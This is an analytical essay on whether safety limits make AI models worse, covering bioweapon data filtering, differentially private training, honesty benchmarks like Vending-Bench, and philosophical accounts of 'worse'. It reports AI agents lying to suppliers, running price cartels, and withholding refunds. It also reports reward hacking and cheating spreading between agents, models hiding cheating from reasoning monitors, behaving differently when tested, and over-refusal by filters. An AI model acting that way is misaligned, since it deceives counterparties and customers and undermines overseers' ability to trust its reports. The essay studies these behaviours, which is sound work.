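In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models with and without text related to biological weapons. A language model extracted key terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 documents on sensitive topics. The strict filter discarded every training document that contained at least two of these terms, which removed 8.42% of the main training set. In the final phase of training, a milder version used a small classifier to keep harmless documents that the strict filter would have discarded, which cut the share removed in that phase from 9.36% to 4.96%. According to EleutherAI's shorter account of the project, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, the filter can process more than 400 million documents. Running it took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

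O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on topics that a weapon builder would need to understand. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right on the original test, so they also scored each possible answer separately to prevent the model from comparing them. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on common sense, reading, general knowledge, and school and college biology barely changed.

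However, the general knowledge scores excluded virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap with the hazardous ones. The filtered model might therefore be much less useful to a vaccine researcher without any of the general scores reflecting it.

Filtering is particularly useful for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain, because retraining does not easily undo it. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of the removed kind of text, more than ten times what models protected only by safety training after pretraining could withstand. But the filtered models could still use the missing information when it was included in a prompt, so an agent with web search could look up what it had never learned. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could use this to its advantage by giving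 only trusted users a database of the missing knowledge.

Anthropic tried a similar filter on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that the filter lowered accuracy on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost a third of its accuracy above chance. Scores for prose, code and general knowledge did not fall significantly. A more aggressive filter mainly reduced performance in harmless chemistry and biology.

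A more precise filter can reduce that loss. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so a model could still learn from the rest of an article that contained a sensitive sentence. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and treated biology as knowledge to keep. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did. Their largest filtered models scored at about chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects.

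In July 2026, Anthropic described a way to make the removal reversible, called GRAM. It gives a model a separate group of artificial neurons for each sensitive subject, so that only the virology group, for example, learns from texts on virology. The developer can then delete that group from the public version of the model and keep it in a version for a vetted laboratory. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* reports that deletion worked about as well as filtering and did not degrade general performance. These tests measured how well the model predicts text, not how well it does real tasks. Anthropic also warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

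Evo 2, a model trained on genomes rather than text, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed with them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours, and that filtering errors can harm data quality.

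### Privacy by adding noise

Language models sometimes memorise passages from their training text and repeat them, including personal details. Differential privacy limits this by making sure that no single record has much influence on the finished model. Suppose D and D′ are two datasets that differ by one record, and M is the training process, which involves some randomness. For any set S of possible models, the guarantee is

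$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The smaller ε and δ are, the less an outsider can learn about whether a record was in the data or what it contained. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter language model that Google trained from the start with ε at most 2 and δ about one in nine billion. Apart from that tiny δ, adding or removing one record can make any given outcome at most e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely. A record here is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, so personal information that appears in many sequences gets weaker protection.

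At each step, differentially private training works out how each sequence would change the model, caps the size of that change, adds the changes together and adds random noise. Suppose the cap is 1 and the noise is typically about 100. A rule of grammar that appears in 10,000 sequences can change the model by up to 10,000, so the model can still learn it despite the noise. A phone number that appears once can change the model by at most 1, which is too little to stand out from the noise. The same is true of an obscure historical fact that appears once, because the cap and the noise apply equally to private details and useful ones.

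| Test | VaultGemma (1 billion parameters) | Gemma 3 (1 billion) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (everyday scenes) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2% | 49.3% | not reported |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

VaultGemma correctly answered fewer than a third as many trivia questions as Gemma 3, Google's ordinary model of the same size, but came within about three points of it on questions about social situations. That fits the explanation about rare facts. But VaultGemma also scored 22 points lower on HellaSwag, which requires few rare facts, so the noise probably slows other learning too. Google says private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from "roughly five years ago".

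Some of the gap may have other causes. VaultGemma used Gemma 2's data and older training recipe, so it differs from Gemma 3 in more than the privacy constraint. The constraint also increases the computing needed for training, which these scores don't measure. Going by the published settings, VaultGemma processed about 53 trillion tokens during training, more than Qwen3 8B did, because it needed very large batches to limit the effect of the noise added for privacy.

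In return, Google detected no memorised text when it prompted the model with the openings of about a million training passages. Every ordinary Gemma model it compared had memorised some. Adding noise only during fine-tuning is less demanding, but it does not protect people whose details were in the original training text.

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured how much of the models' long answers was factual. On science topics, the average was 39.5% for VaultGemma, 50.4% for Gemma 3 and 39.1% for GPT-2. On AI topics, the averages were 43.2%, 51.9% and 27.7%, respectively. A lower trivia score therefore understates the loss to a user who needs reliable facts, since the model may make up what it does not know.

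### Why the prices differ

The amount of text removed is a poor guide to how much a limit weakens a model. Opt-outs and the strict biology filter each removed about 8% of the text and hardly changed general scores, while differential privacy removes no documents and weakens models by far the most.

The availability of substitute data explains much of this. When a newspaper blocks crawlers, a model can learn about the same events from other sites. Large medical publishers seem harder to replace, and openly licensed collections contain little that could replace hobby blogs. Differential privacy leaves no substitutes, because the cap and the noise apply to every record, including those that could fill the gap.

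Substitutes can also run out. The first newspaper to opt out barely affects a model, but each further one leaves fewer sites covering the same topics. Fan and colleagues measured the effect of opt-outs on model performance as of January 2025 and say it may grow as more owners opt out, so a developer who relies on their result in a few years could be badly wrong.

As with misuse filters, the measured loss in performance also depends on whether the benchmark tests the missing knowledge. If one of ten equally weighted tests covered dangerous biology and a filter cut that score from 50% to 25%, the average would fall by 2.5 points, even though the developer intended that cut. Differential privacy, by contrast, affects everything the model learns, so its effect will show up on almost any test.

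### Would the largest models lose more?

All these experiments used models much smaller than the leading ones. Larger models memorise more, so removing data can take more away from them. Fan and colleagues wrote 1,000 four-option questions about facts in New York Times articles. Their small models got 28.9% right when trained with the blocked sites and 27.5% without them. Both scores are barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and the difference is small enough to be chance. OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o got 89.8%. It may have worked out some answers from the options, but a model like that could clearly lose far more than 1.4 points without the blocked sites.

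Large developers may also have less spare text to replace what they filter out. In the opt-out study and both weapons studies, the filtered and unfiltered models trained on equal amounts of text, because the researchers had extra text or could repeat a little. A company that already uses nearly all the text it can find would have to train on less or repeat more.

The evidence is mixed on whether longer training narrows the performance gap caused by limiting data. Fan and colleagues report that the gap across several kinds of factual knowledge became less prominent when they trained for 1.7 trillion tokens instead of 100 billion. But the gap grew on the two medical scores. Adding back the blocked medical pages changed them by −0.4 and +0.6 points after the shorter training, and by +1.6 and +2.4 points after the longer training.

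Rathi and Radford provide the most direct evidence on model size. They trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and found that an ordinary model could match the medical ability of their largest filtered model with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. This gap grew with model size, and GRAM showed a similar pattern up to five billion parameters. The trend helps developers who want to remove dangerous knowledge, because the filter becomes more effective in larger models while other subjects stay largely intact. But if many medical publishers withhold consent and nobody else covers the same material, larger models could fall further behind unfiltered ones in medicine, even while their general scores hold steady.

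Only a few companies can afford to test this on the largest models, because a proper test normally means training a very expensive model twice. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity text from the training data of an open-weight model. It also quotes Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, saying that the big laboratories could do such research but are "incredibly secretive". GRAM could make testing cheaper, because one training run produces versions of a model with and without a given subject, but Anthropic has not used it in any of its Claude models.

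## Do AI agents that may not lie or cheat achieve less?

Limits on training data restrict what a model knows, while a ban on lying or cheating restricts what an agent may do to reach a goal. How much the agent gives up depends on what the forbidden move would have achieved. If an agent running a shop lies to a supplier and gets cheaper stock, the shop makes more money, which an honest agent may have to forgo. But if an agent asked to speed up a program resets the timer instead, the program stays as slow as before. Forbidding that trick lowers the agent's score without leaving the user any worse off.

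### Text games that reward bad behaviour

*Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan, Chan and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure the first kind of loss. Its benchmark, MACHIAVELLI, consists of 134 text adventure games with more than half a million scenes. The player reads a scene, picks an action from a list and earns points for achievements that the game's author chose. A language model labelled the scenes for ethical violations such as deception, theft and killing, for harm to people's wellbeing, and for gains in power. The researchers then compared each agent's total with that of an agent that picked actions at random.

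Agents trained purely to collect points did more harm than the random agent. Pan and colleagues tried to reduce harm in two ways. They told agents built on language models to act morally, and they gave agents trained by trial and error a second model that made harmful actions less likely. Both methods reduced harm, but the agents usually earned fewer points. Pan and colleagues also found Pareto improvements, changes that make a system better on at least one measure and worse on none. Some steered agents earned more points than the random agent and did less harm.

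The random agent is a weak baseline, so this doesn't show that an ethical agent can match the best unethical one. These agents also left many points uncollected, so they had room to improve on both measures at once. A perfect player would have to give up points wherever a game's author had rewarded unethical behavior.

### A year with a vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has built a more businesslike test called *Vending-Bench 2*. A model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year, looking for suppliers, negotiating by email and setting prices. Some suppliers try to exploit it, reliable ones can go out of business, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. According to its instructions, the model will be "judged solely on your bank account balance".

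The table gives average balances for eight models and the conduct Andon Labs recorded. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text available to the model at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows it made the number up on purpose.

| Model | Average balance after a year | Recorded conduct |
|---|---|---|
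| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Deceptive dealing, price cartels |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected cartels |
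| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,017 | Lied to suppliers, withheld refunds, ran a cartel |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices to suppliers |

The two most honest models earned the most and the least, so honesty doesn't explain the difference between high and low earners. Andon Labs attributes the best results to working steadily throughout the year and finding good prices, either by negotiating persistently or by looking for better suppliers.

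The table still can't show how much honesty costs, because the models differ in skill. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol come from the same company, and Astra, the honest one, earned $1,087 more. But Astra also costs $810 a run, compared with $104 for Sol. Subtracting those fees, which the score ignores, shrinks Astra's lead to $381. A clean test would run one model through the same year twice, with and without an effective rule against lying.

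The balances come from solo runs. Andon Labs observed the cartels in a separate version, Vending-Bench Arena, in which several models run machines at the same location and can email one another. Some news reports confuse the two versions. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, for example, attributes the $11,182 to a competitive year in which Opus 5 invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rivals and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. A solo run has no rivals, so broken agreements could not have raised that balance, though the invented bids and ignored complaints could have.

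A better-behaved model has won at least once in the Arena. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 used clean tactics and beat Opus 4.7, which lied to suppliers and denied refunds. The report relies on a post by Sam Altman, who runs the company that makes GPT-5.5. In solo runs, Opus 4.7 earned $3,413 more than GPT-5.5.

### Did better-behaved models earn less?

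Two Claude models behaved better than the models before them and earned less. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. Opus 5.5's solo balance was $1,947 lower than Opus 5's. But refusing to join cartels can't explain a fall in solo earnings, and Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers and refused refunds. The fall could be due to chance, since Andon Labs gives a margin of $2,094 either way on Opus 5's average.

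The earlier case, in May 2026, is harder to dismiss. According to *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs had seen earlier Claude models lie about paying refunds and use their control of supplies to dictate a rival's prices. Opus 4.8 did neither and fixed prices less often, but it also earned less than Opus 4.7.

Andon Labs suspects that Opus 4.8 earned less than Opus 4.7 because of a memory problem. At its highest effort setting, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, so it ran out of space and had to condense its records more than twice as often. At a lower setting, it retained more of its records and earned much more, though still less than Opus 4.7.

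Another explanation is that Opus 4.8 was easy to cheat. Anthropic's own system card listed weak resistance to adversarial agents among the model's faults, according to a post collected by Backlist. According to Spokes Wiki's *Claude Opus 4.8*, the model was about 30 times as likely as Opus 4.7 to fall for a scam. That would lose it money in a test full of dishonest suppliers. A buyer can refuse to lie and still check whether others are lying, so an honest agent doesn't have to be gullible. Training the model to be honest may also have made it more trusting, but nothing published about these runs tests that.

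The next model, Claude Fable 5, makes the pattern less convincing. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that it lied to a supplier about a competitor's lower quote and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock. In other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in nine of 12 runs. Even so, Distill Intelligence lists its Vending-Bench result as an underperformance. The effort setting may have mattered here too. Anthropic corrected the Fable 5 system card to say that the model did best on this test at high effort, not at the maximum.

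In November, Fable 5.2 came 12th for another reason. A Chinese news article, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), relays Andon Labs' account that the model recognized the task as a test and had read the paper describing it. When a supplier went bankrupt or a customer complained, it treated the event as a possible trap. Its orders were too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and it bargained weakly. A suspicious buyer can lose money like this whether or not it is honest.

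### What a lie earns, and what happens when partners remember

Individual lies did save money. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told a competing supplier it was paying $1.00, a price its own supplier had refused. The competitor matched the false figure, which would save $70 on 200 sodas. According to Claude World, Opus 4.6 got a 40% price cut by claiming to order more than 500 units a month exclusively from one supplier. In its review of the year, the same model said that withholding refunds had saved "hundreds of dollars", which would be between a few per cent and about a tenth of its final balance.

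An agent that may not lie loses these gains unless it can get the same prices honestly. It can still ask for $1.00 or look for a supplier who charges that. Sometimes no supplier will offer that price, and then the agent does worse than it would have by lying.

The proof that a constraint cannot raise the best achievable score assumes the constraint changes only the agent's own options. This can be false when other people or agents are involved. For example, a supplier might give credit to a buyer it knows cannot lie about its finances, but demand cash from everyone else. The honest buyer then has an option the others lack, and could earn more because of the constraint.

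Honesty can also pay because a partner remembers being lied to. Suppose the supplier gives the agent a discount worth $10 a week and would withdraw it on discovering the $70 lie. With 40 weeks left, discovery would cost the agent $400, so the lie pays only if the chance of discovery is below 17.5%. With five weeks left, discovery would cost only $50, so the lie pays even if discovery is certain. A real shop usually expects to keep trading, but Vending-Bench ends after a year and its score doesn't include goodwill, so an agent near the end has little financial reason to protect its reputation.

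The best evidence on how partners react comes from a broken price agreement. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes an Arena test in which three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus accused Sol of manipulation and matched the new price. Sol then asked the simulated management, which never intervened in anything, to punish Opus for breaking the agreement.

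Whether Sol profited from the betrayal depends on what happened to prices next. Suppose each machine sells 30 bottles a day when prices are equal. At $2.15, each earns $19.50. Sol takes all 90 sales at $2.14 and earns $57.60, a gain of $38.10. If all three machines then charge $2.14, Sol earns only 30 cents a day less than under the original agreement, so it stays ahead for months. If prices instead fall to $1.60, each machine earns $3 a day and Sol's gain is gone by the third day.

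Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. It also gives Opus 5's winning balance as $11,182, but that is the solo figure, so it isn't evidence that breaking agreements was profitable. Some of the agreements were to fix prices, which harms customers. An ethical agent would not have made them, and a model that keeps them is reliable but not ethical. There is still no good measurement of how much agents that deal fairly with everyone earn from their reputation.

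### Cheating that leaves the task undone

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* gives an example from a set of AI research tasks. An agent must speed up a program that fine-tunes a model, without changing the resulting weights by more than a small amount. The scoring script times the program and compares its weights with a reference copy. An agent can pass both checks by copying the reference weights. The program then finishes almost at once because it no longer trains anything, so it can't be used to fine-tune a new model.

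METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, found that some models cheated on this task almost every time. In June 2025, METR reported increasingly clear examples of cheating across its evaluations. NIST, the American standards agency, warns that the problem is especially serious for agents, because an agent that can run code has many more ways to reach an unintended solution, including changing the tests.

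The way an evaluator counts these cheats can more than double a model's score. METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to a news report by Smith, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 has a horizon of about 5.7 hours under METR's standard scoring, which treats cheating as failure, and 13 hours if successful cheats count as passes. Someone who took 13 hours as the baseline would conclude that banning cheating removes more than half of the model's ability.

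Most of that apparent loss is not a loss of ability, but the lower score may slightly understate what the model can do. Suppose a model passes 70 of 100 tasks, 50 by doing them properly and 20 by cheating. Counting the cheats as failures gives a score of 50. If the model had been unable to cheat, it might have done eight of those 20 tasks properly and scored 58. An evaluator would have to close the loopholes and run the tasks again to find out, because rescoring old attempts can't show what the model would have done without cheating.

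### How cheating spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used programming problems in which one test was wrong. For example, a program might have to add up a shopping basket worth $30 when the test expects $31. A correct program fails that test, but an agent can cheat by adding a line that returns 31 for exactly that basket. The instructions forbade such tricks. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed or report the faulty test.

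In the first experiment, only 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams, each agent could open a record of its teammates' earlier code, marked "accepted" if it had passed the tests. A third of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When agents working alone got that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

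Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 (34%) of the 172 agents who saw those cheats in the record still cheated. One likely reason is that the teammate's code showed them how to pass the faulty test, which every correct program failed.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheat in each, and let every agent see the code of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but it reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

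Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. If agents had been scored on passing that test, Opus 5.5 would have scored zero, while a GPT-5.6 model that cheated 96% of the time after seeing one accepted cheat would have scored nearly full marks. The honest agents lost no useful work, because no correct program could have passed the test.

Cheating can also inflate a model's score more in a team than when it works alone, so a ban on cheating would seem to lower the score more in the team. However, Vaid's tasks were designed to encourage cheating. All of them had a faulty test, and most experiments started with a planted cheat, so the percentages don't show how often teams cheat in ordinary work. The ranking of models may also differ between studies. Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than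 GPT-5.5 did.

### Measures of honesty can be gamed too

A developer might try to correct inflated scores by penalising cheating during training. In October 2026, Google described a case in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces the company's safety work on the model, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from the accompanying *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

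During this small training run, which was not part of any released model, words associated with cheating became 61% less common in the reasoning. Signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheats that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a similar run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed about the same.

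If cheating rose in proportion to the signs of it, every 1,000 cheats at the start would have become 1,260 by the end, and the silent ones would have risen from 112 to about 459. A company that monitored only the wording would have recorded a 61% improvement while its model cheated more often and was harder to catch.

A model can also behave better when it has evidence that someone is measuring its behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at one task designed to tempt it, but in 7% when the prompt included a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring behaviour. The same line made almost no difference for Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it.

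Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time across peralice's whole benchmark, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But some of Fable 5.2's solutions looked honest only because it had misreported the numbers in its own code. These tests are quick and tentative, as peralice acknowledges, but they are a reason to doubt any claim that a model has become honest without performing worse, if the evidence for its honesty comes from tests it could recognise.

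### Which losses are real

One way to sort these cases is to ask whether the user would still have what they asked for after learning exactly how the agent got its score. When the agent lied about soda prices, the owner still got cheaper soda. An agent that won't tell that lie may therefore leave its owner with less money, which is a real loss whether or not the owner had a right to the money. When the agent copied the weights, the user didn't get a faster program, so marking that attempt as a failure only corrects the score.

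Withheld refunds and cartels fall in between because the money reaches the account, but outside a simulation a customer can dispute the charge and a regulator can fine the company. If a cartel earns the company $2,000 a year but carries a 5% yearly risk of a $50,000 fine, the expected fine is $2,500 a year, so the company would be better off with an agent that refused to join. Vending-Bench doesn't subtract such fines, so for these practices it probably overstates how much a real business would lose by using an honest agent.

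## What should count as worse?

When an honest shop agent pays full price for soda, its owner has less money. But a smaller profit does not by itself make an honest shopkeeper a bad one, so we need a standard for judging shopkeepers before we can call the agent worse.

### Worse as a what?

The philosopher Peter Geach argued in *Good and Evil* (1956) that a thing can be good or bad only as a particular kind of thing. Suppose one person can see that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car. Together they know it is a red car. But nobody can combine "it is good" with "it is a car" to learn that it is a good car, because what makes a car good depends on what cars are for.

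"Worse" works the same way, and "system" and "model" are poor nouns to attach it to. Geach thought that "thing" and "event" were too empty to supply any standard for judging something good or bad. In his view, Caesar's murder was a bad thing to happen to a living organism and a good fate for a man who wanted people to worship him, but it made no sense to ask whether it was a good or bad event. More specific nouns supply more of a standard, though some still leave much of it unspecified.

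A lender makes loans to get the money back with a profit. By that standard, a model that turns away reliable borrowers is a worse lender. A model that profits from hidden fees might be a good lender, just as Geach allowed that a man can be a good burglar. If we judge the model as a licensed bank, the standard includes obeying the law, so illegal hidden fees make it worse.

The definition of "doctor" includes more ethics, because a doctor's job is to serve the patient. A medical system that refuses to recommend a profitable but useless test may lower the hospital's income without being a worse doctor.

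"Assistant", the word companies often use for their chatbots, is the hardest of the three. Assistants follow other people's instructions, so refusing one looks like a failure, but few employers would openly call an assistant bad for refusing to forge an invoice. People disagree about many requests that fall between forging an invoice and writing a harmless short story about aliens, and calling the system an assistant doesn't settle whether refusing them is a failure.

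Geach also separated skill from conduct, since a good chess move need not be a good human act. Similarly, an answer can be excellent chemistry and still be a bad thing to give to a poisoner. He thought nobody could escape the standard for human acts, because people can decline to play chess but can't avoid choosing how to act. A company can likewise ignore a chess benchmark, but it remains responsible for what it sells.

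Critics reply that people do call things bad without meaning that they are bad examples of their kind. Someone may think a nuclear missile is a terrible thing while accepting that it would work perfectly. If the critics are right, an unconstrained model could be a better model and also a worse thing to have in the world, so anyone who calls a model worse would have to explain which they mean.

### Limits and goals

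Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), distinguished two ways a moral rule can guide action. It can be a goal, something to bring about as much as possible, or a side constraint, a limit on what one may do in pursuit of any goal. An agent with the goal of reducing lies in a market would tell one lie to prevent a rival from telling five, but an agent with a side constraint against lying would not.

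Developers often turn a rule into a goal without intending to, by adding a penalty to the score. If f is the money an option earns and v is the number of lies it requires, the two designs are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{penalty:} \quad & \max_x \; f(x) - \lambda\, v(x) \\
\text{side constraint:} \quad & \max_x \; f(x) \quad \text{subject to } v(x) = 0
\end{aligned}$$

An agent penalized $100 for each lie won't lie to save $70 on soda, but it will lie to save $500. In a single fixed problem, a high enough penalty produces the same choice as a limit that rules out lying. But if the stakes rise enough, the penalized agent will tell a lie that the limit would still rule out.

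Judith Jarvis Thomson and other philosophers have discussed a case in which five patients will die without transplants and a healthy patient has organs that would save them all. A surgeon who observes such a limit and refuses to kill the healthy patient leaves four fewer people alive than a surgeon who kills. Few people would conclude that the one who refuses is a worse surgeon. She is no less skilled, and a surgeon has a duty to each patient, including the healthy one. Nozick's own reason for such limits was that people lead separate lives. A patient killed for the other five gets nothing in return, and there is no larger being that benefits from the net gain of four lives.

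The four lives are still a real loss. Nozick's distinction means only that we can't infer from this loss that whoever keeps the limit is worse at the job. Many consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, think we can infer this, at least in an imaginary case where nobody ever finds out. Nozick left open whether a side constraint should be broken to prevent a catastrophe.

Not every moral refusal deserves this defence, because it matters whether the forbidden act would have wronged someone. If a surgeon won't give blood transfusions because of her own religion, patients who want them may die, and her refusal protects nobody's rights. She is a worse surgeon for those patients.

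Misuse filters produce both kinds of refusal. A filter prevents a wrong when it denies attack code to someone who plans to shut down a hospital's computers. But when it sends a cancer researcher's question to a weaker model, it withholds a better answer that would have wronged no one. A company can still defend a broad filter by arguing that it prevents more harm than it causes. That argument is about goals, so the company must count what the researcher lost.

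### Three ways to count ethical conduct

People who compare AI systems can account for ethics in three ways. They can score only task success and report conduct alongside it, make good conduct part of the score, or measure the two separately and combine them using stated weights.

Whether a constrained assistant performs worse than an unconstrained one depends heavily on how "worse" is defined. For example, in a hypothetical test of 1,000 requests, 950 are harmless and 50 are harmful. The unconstrained assistant tries to help with all of them, while the constrained one refuses all the harmful requests and a few harmless ones.

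| | Unconstrained | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests answered well (of 950) | 900 | 880 |
| Harmful requests answered (of 50) | 50 | 0 |
| Score for task success alone | 95.0% | 88.0% |
| Score if refusing a harmful request counts as success | 90.0% | 93.0% |

If a test scores only task success, people with different morals can use the same number. Vending-Bench works this way. Its score is a bank balance, and the lies and cartels are described separately. But readers may remember the ranking and forget the description. The score is also less neutral than it looks, because someone has to decide how to weigh different errors, and because a constraint that works must lower the score if the test includes harmful requests. The constrained assistant loses seven points here, five of them for doing what its developer wanted.

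Making conduct part of the score fits how we use words such as "doctor", but one objection is that the claim "ethical systems perform worse" then becomes false by definition. If every violation counts as a failure, a rule that forbids only violations can never lower the best available score, so nobody would need to run a test to refute the claim. A lender could announce that its fair model performs better without mentioning that more of its loans went unpaid.

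The objection is right about the harmful requests but doesn't apply to the harmless ones. The constrained assistant gave 20 fewer good answers to harmless requests, which counts against it under either score. If it had given 60 fewer, it would have scored 89% with conduct included, below the unconstrained assistant. So even on this definition, tests can show that a constraint makes a system worse through side effects such as over-refusal or reduced mathematical ability. A harder problem is that someone has to decide what good conduct is, and a developer who does so is setting the standard for judging its own system.

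An exchange rate between harm and benefit makes the moral judgement explicit. Suppose the harm from one harmful answer is w times the benefit of one good answer to a harmless request. The unconstrained assistant then scores 900 − 50w and the constrained one 880, so the constrained one is better whenever w is above 0.4. But a finite rate cannot express a side constraint, because at any value of w, enough good recipes and travel plans will outweigh one set of instructions for a biological weapon.

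Ruth Chang's introduction to *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Practical Reason* (1997) raises a further difficulty. She distinguishes values that lack a common unit from things that cannot be compared, which people often confuse. Things may still be comparable when their values have no common unit. Mozart is plainly more creative than a hopeless painter, although nobody can measure music and painting on one scale. Chang also holds that every comparison is made in some respect, which is close to Geach's demand for a noun.

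In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Chang argues that two things can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal. Chang calls such things "on a par". For example, one assistant might be better at programming and another more candid about its mistakes, with neither seeming better overall. If the two were exactly equal, a version of the first that solved one more programming problem in a thousand would have to be better than the second. Most people still wouldn't say that it is. Other philosophers, including John Broome, think that cases like this show only that "better" is vague.

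On either account, a buyer learns very little from a small lead on an index that adds honesty to programming. Publishing the break-even rate, which is 0.4 in the invented test, is more useful. If the harmful requests were for code to attack hospitals, almost everyone would put w far above 0.4 and wouldn't need to agree on an exact figure. If they were for slightly rude jokes, many people would put w below 0.4 and reasonably prefer the unconstrained assistant.

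The separate counts should therefore come first, since nobody can recover them from a single figure such as 93%.

### The choice of baseline

A verdict also depends on the alternative. Four baselines are common, and each suits a different decision.

| Baseline | What the comparison can tell |
|---|---|
| The same model without the constraint | How much the constraint takes away |
| The developer's previous model | Whether customers are better off than before the release |
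| A rival's model | Which product to buy |
| No release | Whether the product does more good than harm |

The same product can look better or worse depending on which model it is compared with. Fable, for example, scored below Mythos and above Opus. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argued in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that many angry users had compared Fable with the wrong model. Anthropic was never going to sell Mythos to the public, so the alternative to Fable was Opus. Without Fable, users who got Opus for about 5% of their requests would have had it for all of them.

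Scores from the time support this. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 scored 64.9 on the Artificial Analysis index with its fallback answers included, 3.5% higher than Opus 4.8. It also set a record on Humanity's Last Exam despite its refusals.

The argument shows that the release left most customers better off, but not that the filters were well made. Anthropic decided what the alternative would be, and any company can make a restriction look generous by pointing out that it might have released nothing. Anthropic could also have released Fable with narrower filters. Mowshowitz urged it to narrow them, cutting the 5% to 1% and then to 0.1%.

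The baseline of no release matters most to people who don't use the product. A filtered model may give criminals a little help that they wouldn't get from an unreleased one. For a possible victim, releasing Fable could therefore be better than releasing Mythos but worse than releasing neither.

### Worse for whom?

Averages over users also hide choices about whose requests are limited and whether those people are told. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to limit the model's help with building frontier language models without telling the people affected. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. After an outcry, it reversed the policy within 48 hours, so that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic warned that this would cause more false alarms, because people can probe a visible limit and learn to get around it.

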